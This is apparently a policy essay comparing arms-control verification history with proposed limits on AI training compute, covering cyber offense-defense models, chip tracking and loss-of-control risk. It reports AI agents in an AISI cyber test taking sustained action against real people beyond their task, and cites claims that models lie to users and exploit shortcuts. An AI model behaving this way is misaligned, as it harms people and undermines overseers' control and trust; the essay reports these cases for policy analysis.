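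Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A government that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige wants others to know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid, as in South Africa. These are good reasons in the case of finished bombs, but weaker ones for abandoned research or a few extra warheads in an already large arsenal.

### How much oversight treaties have

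Few agreements have had anything like the systems in the table. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. It was one of two short studies from a two-day research event in April 2026 that used Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. In the top category, an independent body can check what states report. In the next, states report on themselves, and in the one below that, the parties can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. The study counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

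Countries may still have watched each other under agreements with "no oversight". The 1817 British-American agreement on Great Lakes warships had no inspectors, but each side could see the other's ships. The four categories also have no obvious place for satellites. The study counts SALT among the products of a golden era of independent inspection, although SALT I had no inspectors.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores how demanding verification was in 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is based on six features. The number of methods and the depth of access count most, followed by whether inspections were automatic and how many stages of a weapon's life they covered. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for satellites count least.

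START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were so many exceptions that the study gives more weight to politics, particularly whether both sides had an equal interest in checking each other.

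These scores depend heavily on how the treaties were coded. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17.35, although it lets inspectors go anywhere on the continent at any time. The scores also measure what governments agreed to on paper. Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, and those under New START stopped in 2020.

### After detection

Good monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on what it finds. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, and the following year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé distinguished two military responses: a restorative response, which returns the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty, and a punitive response, which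 leaves the violator worse off than if there had been no treaty.

Iklé thought that merely undoing a cheat's gains was a poor deterrent, and summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose that successful cheating is worth 10 to a state and that being caught leaves it no worse off than if it had complied. Even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, it can expect to gain 1 by cheating. If the response instead leaves it 5 worse off, it can expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection passes two-thirds. But the punishing state has to spend more on arms and risk a faster race. Iklé doubted that democracies would do this for long, or that world opinion would help much, since people soon forget.

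Coe and Vaynman's model gives slightly more reason for hope, because in it a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement. Iklé's pessimistic calculation applies to a state that would lose little if the treaty ended.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, already having one would give a country a head start on a national missile defence. Around 1980 the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointing north-east across Soviet territory.

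American satellites found the Soviet radar in 1983, when it was still years from working. The United States complained through the commission the two countries had set up in 1972 to discuss compliance. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and England.

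The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty. In 1986 it gave up the SALT II limits, partly citing Soviet violations, and it later insisted it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the intelligence committee, complained in the 1980s that the debate over Soviet violations was lost in "technical and legalistic trivia" and left out the state of America's own forces.

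In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it had been an open violation. Soviet accounts suggest that the military had chosen the site largely because building in the far north would have cost more. Six years passed between discovery and correction, but the radar never operated. The threat to withhold a new treaty probably helped because by then Gorbachev wanted one, though the same threat might have achieved much less with his predecessors.

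### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its germ-weapons programme around the time it signed it. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made real vaccines and medicines. There were no inspectors, and satellites were not much help because the weapons work and the civilian work looked similar.

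In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak and asked Moscow about it in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Reagan administration then damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. It failed to persuade many American allies, and Roberts thinks the episode led them to distrust American evidence of violations.

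Firm evidence that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came only in October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain that month. The British and American governments pressed Gorbachev in private but said little in public, because they wanted his cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms. Iklé had predicted that governments would hold back in this way when they had other policies that seemed "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion".

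President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and the visitors never got into Russia's military biological laboratories. The US government still says Russia has an offensive programme.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre to check the reactor fuel there, but some of the secret work took place in neighbouring buildings that they had no routine right to enter.

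According to Baker, this gap in the rules arose because the governments negotiating them around 1970 tended to assume that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, that most countries couldn't build a complete fuel cycle, and that nobody would accept inspectors with a right to go anywhere. Iraq disproved the first two assumptions. It relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then published because it seemed obsolete.

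Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War, when defectors and intrusive inspections exposed a programme it had kept secret for about nine years. Inspectors then destroyed equipment under a Security Council mandate. This exceptionally strong response was possible only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost.

The IAEA then began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and asking for building designs earlier. The Additional Protocols gave inspectors access to many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Rafael Grossi, who later headed the agency, compared Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on safety.

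### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed tests at those ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had exploited this exception by first flying a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then firing it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked legal alone, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

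Russia began testing the missile in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014, but for years gave few details, partly to protect its sources. Russia denied the accusation. By early 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launch canister and claimed that the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, which observers could not verify by looking at the canister.

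Baker finds the timing ambiguous and tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. That seems fair, since the complaint came about five years after the first tests but some three years before the reported deployment. The American response failed, because neither the Obama administration's diplomacy nor the Trump administration's threat to build similar missiles changed Russia's mind. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile of the formerly banned range 16 days later, which fits Iklé's idea of restoration. Some American officials had wanted such missiles anyway, for use against China, which the treaty did not bind.

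The dates below are approximate, especially for when each violation began.

| Violation | Time before outsiders had good evidence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 3–4 years | Moscow agreed to demolish it after 6 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years, with strong suspicions after 4 | Admission after 3 years, never fully checked |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 9 years | Inspectors dismantled it after a war |
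| 9M729 missile | 5 years | No correction; the treaty ended 6 years later |

Other countries did not detect Iraq's violation in time. The United States did detect Russia's 9M729 missile in time, but had no response that Russia feared. Evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme was poor, and other governments were reluctant to act on it. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was large and easy to see, yet correcting the violation still took longer than detecting it. If other countries had had only months to respond, they would have been too late in all four cases.

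### New START after the inspectors left

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, had one of the most demanding verification systems ever used. The United States and Russia updated a shared database on their forces every six months and sent each other about 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For instance, each country notified the other when one of its heavy bombers left its home country for more than 24 hours.

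The inspectors checked whether the declarations were true. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides the annual quota of 18 inspections into ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) explains that inspectors at a missile or submarine base could choose one missile and count its warheads. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, inspectors choosing ten at random each year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them within a year and an 88 per cent chance within two. If only one in a hundred did, the chance within a year would be about 10 per cent. The inspections were therefore likely to expose large-scale cheating but could easily miss violations on a small scale, which hardly mattered in an arsenal of 1,550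 warheads.

The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections under New START in 2020, and they had not resumed when Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits on weapons (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia also stopped supplying data, and the United States withheld its own in return.

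The limits seem to have mostly held. The U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, and reported that it could no longer give Russian totals. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes successive American reports that found no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". The United States thought that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024. It could not be sure even with good satellites, which suggests that inspections had provided information that satellites could not.

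New START allowed one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that Trump turned the offer down and that no negotiations had begun by December. American officials wanted China included. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

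The United States and Russia no longer have binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces, inspections of them, or required exchanges of data about them. Both countries still have satellites and other intelligence. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, they also maintain older measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, such as warning each other of missile launches through centres staffed around the clock. These warnings help prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, but they don't show how many warheads the missiles carry, and that number could change fairly quickly. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports a warning from Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, that Russia could quickly pull ahead in adding warheads to existing missiles if the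 United States began to expand its forces.

### Does verification cause compliance?

The treaties with the strongest verification have good compliance records, but that doesn't show that verification caused the compliance. A government that intends to comply has less to fear from inspectors, so it is more likely to admit them and might have complied just as well without inspections.

Russia's conduct after 2020 fits this second view. Inspections ended, then data exchanges, but Russia seems to have stayed at or very near the limits for three more years. Its reasons probably included cost and the knowledge that the United States could add warheads too. This is weak evidence, though, because the United States was still watching by satellite and a few years is a short time to expand a nuclear force.

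Russia developed the 9M729 cruise missile after INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001. Continued inspections might not have stopped it, because inspectors had visited only declared sites and had no right to search a test range for a new cruise missile.

Where governments cheated is better evidence of whether inspection deters them. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full IAEA safeguards. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel to build a bomb quickly, but the war prevented this. Until then it had left that fuel alone for years while spending heavily on secret plants elsewhere. Iran, Libya and Syria also cheated outside the inspected sites. Since these governments were willing to break the rules, they probably avoided the inspected sites because of the inspections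 rather than out of good faith.

Verification affects how states cheat more than whether they do. It can still be valuable, because building a secret plant costs more and takes longer than diverting existing material, and it gives intelligence agencies something to find. Verification is much less useful when the secret route is nearly as cheap and fast as the open one, as it was for Soviet germ weapons. And in cases like the 9M729, where a state has decided it would rather have the weapon than the treaty, verification can show the other side what is happening but can't provide a response.

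## Applying the defence test to advanced AI

A missile shield only has to stop the rival's warheads. Advanced AI could endanger a country in three ways, and each calls for a different defence.

| Danger | Possible defence | Does it work without the rival's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival uses stronger AI to attack or coerce | Cyber defence, with nuclear deterrence behind it | Partly |
| Criminals, terrorists or other states misuse AI | Cyber defence, vaccines and other biological countermeasures | Partly |
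| People lose control of an AI system | Methods of making AI systems safe and containing them | Only for a country's own systems |

A government may feel well protected against one of these dangers and helpless against another. Its interest in a limit on training compute then depends on which danger worries it most.

### How good AI has become at breaking into networks

The best public evidence on attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of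 ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. By May the best result was six out of ten, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and a model had completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened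 cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no passwords. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

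For the defence condition, the bigger limitation is that AISI measured only attack. The simulated company had no AI system of its own to find and close the gaps first. The results show that attackers are improving quickly, but defenders might be improving just as quickly. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used leading models to look for weaknesses in their own cloud systems. They found the exercise valuable, but one organisation's experience is limited evidence.

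Real-world evidence is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5's launch caused no cyber catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is reassuring about criminals using a commercial product with its safeguards on, but much less so about a rival government, which could use its own model without safeguards. AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it isn't clear how much of the work the AI did.

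Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) seems to expect defence to work if people put in the effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the necessary tools and standards already exist and that "what is new is the urgency". He wants organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. He also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, still hopes for a global agreement on AI, so the British government evidently doesn't see a workable cyber defence as a reason to give up on limits.

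### When more investment favours the defender

Cyber defence may get easier as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show how with a model of software flaws. Suppose a system contains N flaws. An attacker's effort finds A of them at random, and the defender's effort finds and fixes D. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

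A × (1 − D/N),

where neither A nor D can exceed N. With 100 flaws, the model gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, further effort on both sides helps the defender, because few flaws remain for the attacker to find alone. Similarly, half a border wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go through the gap.

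Missile defence probably never reaches the turning point. A defender would have to block every path to the target, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think interceptors would get in each other's way before they could do that. In the earlier missile example, three interceptors for each of 1,000 warheads let 27 through, and if both sides double their forces, 54 get through. So a state could reasonably give up on stopping missiles and still hope to make its software secure.

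AI could move both sides along this curve by making it much easier to search for software flaws. Nobody knows where most software now lies on the curve. A large technology company that continually searches its code may be past the halfway point, while a hospital with old equipment is probably well short of it.

The defender does better if both sides use the same AI system, because two copies will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, and the defender's copy is certain to find half of those the attacker finds and has an even chance of finding each of the others. The number of usable flaws then falls from 25 to 12 or 13. If the copies always found the same flaws, it would fall to zero.

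That argument holds only if the defender searches at least as early as the attacker and fixes what it finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many organisations invest too little in defence for Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to help them. A government that finds a flaw in software both countries use may also keep it secret for spying instead of reporting it. If one country has a much stronger private model, the two sides are no longer using the same system, and the stronger model can find flaws that the other country's defenders miss.

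AI defences could also become targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to erode the defender's AI. The more AI the defender installs, the more there is to erode, so an early advantage for defence can shrink as the defender spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach a different result because, in their model, extra defence never gives the attacker anything new to attack. Without data on how often AI defences fail under attack, it is hard to choose between the two models.

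A compute limit that caps the quality of both sides' AI could therefore help or hurt defenders, depending on where the two sides are on the curve. Even if it helped defenders, it might not calm the rivalry. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because deterring attacks then takes large forces and the wars that still happen are big. If attackers start with a large advantage, a modest gain for defenders could make both countries worse off by reducing that advantage to a middling one.

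### Misuse by others

AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. People with doctorates or similar expertise correctly answer 38 per cent of the biology questions AISI uses to test models, and the leading models now do far better. Answering questions differs from doing laboratory work, but AISI has also seen models make considerable progress in planning experiments and working out why they failed.

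Biological countermeasures include disease surveillance, protective equipment, drugs and vaccines. The evidence on AI's effect in biology is weaker than for cyber attacks, and less encouraging for the defender. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that suggests attack currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a very capable AI system may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker system helped to develop. Cures also take time to test and manufacture. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, but the disease still spread for about eleven months between the publication of the virus's genome and their approval. Governments control exports of dangerous pathogens and laboratory equipment, which suggests that they don't rely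 on treatment alone.

Dangerous abilities also spread quickly beyond the companies that first develop them. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber attack abilities in 2027.

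Like gas masks, protection against misuse doesn't weaken a rival's deterrent, so both governments can build it and still agree to a limit.

### Losing control of an AI system

The third danger is that, even if nobody intends harm, an AI system might pursue goals its developers never meant it to have and become capable enough to resist correction. Scher and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction and argue that developers are not on track to prevent it. They point out that users can still get models to break their rules fairly easily, and that models exploit unintended shortcuts and lie to users despite developers' efforts to stop this.

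There is some protection against smaller failures. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring them in real time. AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. So at least one government body expects containment to work well enough for today's systems, but it discovered what was missing through a failure. With a much more capable system, the first failure might be too serious to correct.

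Even excellent safety methods protect a country only from the systems that use them. If China loses control of an AI system, American safety research is no help unless Chinese developers have adopted it. Each government therefore has a reason to share its safety methods, which was never true of missile defences. But methods that make an AI system reliably follow orders also make it a better weapon, and a government that trusts those methods has less reason to accept limits on training compute.

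The danger also changes the incentives in the arms-race table at the start. In that table, a state gets 4 if only it arms, 3 if neither arms, 2 if both arm and 1 if only its rival arms. Suppose each AI project independently has some chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both countries with 0.

| Chance of catastrophe per project | If the rival shows restraint: arm / restrain | If the rival arms: arm / restrain |
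|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 / 3.0 | 1.6 / 0.9 |
| 30% | 2.8 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 0.7 |
| 60% | 1.6 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 0.4 |

Whatever its rival does, each state still does better by arming at 10 per cent and by holding back at 60 per cent. In between, each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other is doing the same, and otherwise it arms. In that range, verification mainly reassures governments that already want to comply.

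These numbers are as artificial as the original ranks, and the result depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If catastrophe counts as −20 instead of 0, a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone once the risk passes about 4 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and his company still builds leading models. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, which matches the middle row, where a player races if he expects others to.

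### A lead as a form of protection

A government that expects to keep its lead in AI may not need a separate defence against a rival's AI. With better AI, it could find flaws in its own software before the rival does, recognise attacks sooner and threaten a stronger response. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents extending the American lead over China as a way to give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

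The December test shows how much a small lead could matter, since the older OpenAI model never solved a range that its successors solved every time. The same lead is also worth more when progress is faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and later models beat both trends. A developer six months ahead could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's at the slower rate and 2.4 times as long at the faster one.

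But six months is a short lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about that time if the United States paused alone, and theft could shorten the lead further. Supporters of a race can answer that the gap might widen abruptly if AI begins to do most AI research, because the leader's systems would then improve themselves fastest. That is possible, but the leader would be relying on the gap widening when the risk of losing control was greatest.

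A lead in AI can also achieve only so much against a nuclear-armed rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, would let a state destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons or stop every one in flight. The state could not rehearse either operation under realistic conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Nuclear weapons therefore give the follower some protection from the worst that the leader could do, although they are of little use against espionage or an attack that cripples the power grid.

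Even if Fearon is right about the technology, his argument may not reassure anyone. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail might attack first. Sarah Kreps thinks getting through this uncertain period quickly could make miscalculation less likely, while Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments careless. Kreps's argument depends on openness about progress, but a country that relies on its lead for protection has good reason to be secretive.

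### Threatening to disable the rival's project

A country that is behind in AI has no lead to defend it, but it might threaten to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

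One objection is that a state retaliates for a nuclear attack after it happens, but has to disable an AI project before the project succeeds. The state must therefore know how advanced the project is, which is difficult if the important progress is in research rather than in large buildings. Defenders of the idea can reply that deterrence has never needed exact lines, and that a government unsure how far it can go may stop early, though the same uncertainty could lead its rival to strike too early.

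Sabotage may also only delay a project, because its developers can repair equipment and may have copies of the model elsewhere. A delay could still be useful if the two governments used it to negotiate, but a threat to delay the leader by three months is much weaker than a threat to destroy its cities.

The leader can prepare for an attack as well. Mueller writes that a state can protect its AI programme by hardening or hiding it, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival enough that the rival sees no need to attack. Hardening has the closest nuclear parallel. If the United States made its data centres almost invulnerable, China would lose its means of stopping an American bid for dominance, much as it would lose its means of retaliation if the United States had a missile shield. Threats of sabotage can therefore keep the balance stable only if both countries leave their projects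 vulnerable to attack.

Retaliation is harder to judge. If an attack is secret, the victim may not know whom to punish, which makes attacking less risky and a mistaken response more likely. In an open attack the victim would know who was responsible, but the attacker would be striking the territory of a nuclear power. A government might doubt that its rival would take that risk over a computer project, at least until it was clear what the project could do.

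A threat of sabotage can support an agreement instead of replacing it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for disrupting dangerous AI projects if other enforcement fails. This would give the parties a way to respond to violations like Russia's 9M729 missile, which the United States detected but could not stop. They would still need to detect the violation early enough.

### When the weapon is also the defence

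During the Cold War, even a government that wanted many missiles could see that they would not stop incoming ones. Interceptors were separate machines, so negotiators could limit the two separately. With AI, a single training run can produce a model that finds flaws for attackers to exploit and for defenders to repair, so a cap on training compute limits both uses.

This gives a leading country a reason to refuse a limit even if it admits that no shield exists. Ferguson (2026), for example, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that only defences run by AI could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-controlled drones. He considers proposals for AI limits unwise and nearly impossible to verify. His doubts about verification rest largely on how easily a state can hide software and data, a problem that a cap on compute is designed to avoid, though he also thinks AI chips have spread too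 widely to control. His argument about defence would still apply even if inspectors could count every chip. A government that accepts it would rather race than stop, because stopping would let its rival catch up.

The argument is strongest when the main danger comes from the rival. A lead offers little protection against an engineered disease, and a faster race makes it more likely that someone loses control of an AI system. A leading country that rejected a cap while it worried mostly about China could therefore accept one after a frightening accident in its own laboratories, even if cyber defence and the size of its lead had not changed.

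A leading country might also sign because it expected to lose its lead anyway, much as Laird and Packard accepted limits on missile defence once Congress seemed unlikely to fund it. Fist and colleagues worry that a public backlash against AI could bring broad bans on new data centres in the United States. An American government that expected such bans would have a reason to seek a treaty that restrained China too.

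## Applying the detection test to training compute

Before relying on a cap on training compute, each government would want to know how many AI chips its rival had, where they were and what they were being used for. It would also need a way to find chips that the rival had not declared. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would use a hidden one, and the inspections at declared sites would do little to stop it.

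Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from this weakest-link reasoning. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 interviews with experts and proposes six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
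- programmes that protect and encourage whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Each of the six layers could in principle support a complete check, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. But the scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and some of the proposed caps are well below that level.

### How large a forbidden run is

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A thousand chips take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and draw 1.4 megawatts (MW). A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 160,000 chips for 90 days and draws about 225 MW.

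| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips and power for a 90-day run | Chips and power for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 chips, 0.45 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 chips, 225 MW | 40,000 chips, 55 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 79,000 chips, 111 MW |

A cheat that trains its model over a year instead of three months needs only a quarter as many chips, but it has to escape notice for four times as long and gets its model nine months later. The equipment for a year-long run at 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed cap, fits in a shipping container. Even a year-long run at 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest, uses about as much electricity as 90,000 American homes.

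### Counting the chips

Counting chips as they leave the factory is easier than searching for them later, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. Under this system, a factory has to stop production if inspectors can't track its output.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors looking for a single huge building could miss the project.

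Inspectors could detect diverted chips by asking to see a random sample of registered chips instead of all of them. Suppose a country has registered two million chips and secretly moved some of them to a hidden site. If 160,000 are missing, a sample of 36 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance, the sample has to be about 600 if 10,000 are missing, and about 6,000 if 1,000 are missing. Even the largest sample is feasible, so a good register would make it risky to divert chips from declared sites.

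Chips that never entered the register are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work on tracing owners. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips working together could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in a month, although these chips presumably have many owners in many countries.

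Some of the missing chips may be in China illegally. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, Trump recently ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, the third he has authorised this year. Smuggling gives China a reason not to declare all its chips, because a full list would show how many had got through and might lead investigators to the suppliers. Iraq had a similar reason not to declare everything in the 1990s. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might help, but it would be awkward for an American government that had just promised to punish the smugglers.

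The United States and friendly countries are trying to tighten control of the supply chain. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised in November to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Their customs and sales records could help inspectors. But the partners do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. China is also outside the group, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

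China is also developing its own chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks it is probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. American inspectors would still need access to Chinese chip factories, which the Chinese government might consider as sensitive as the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect secret factories for advanced chips in the next few years, because they are too large and complex to hide.

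### Establishing where they are

Inspectors can already count the chips in a declared building. Scher and Thiergart describe visits followed by permanent cameras to show that no chips leave, and they think governments could start this immediately. They also think letting inspectors see more can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

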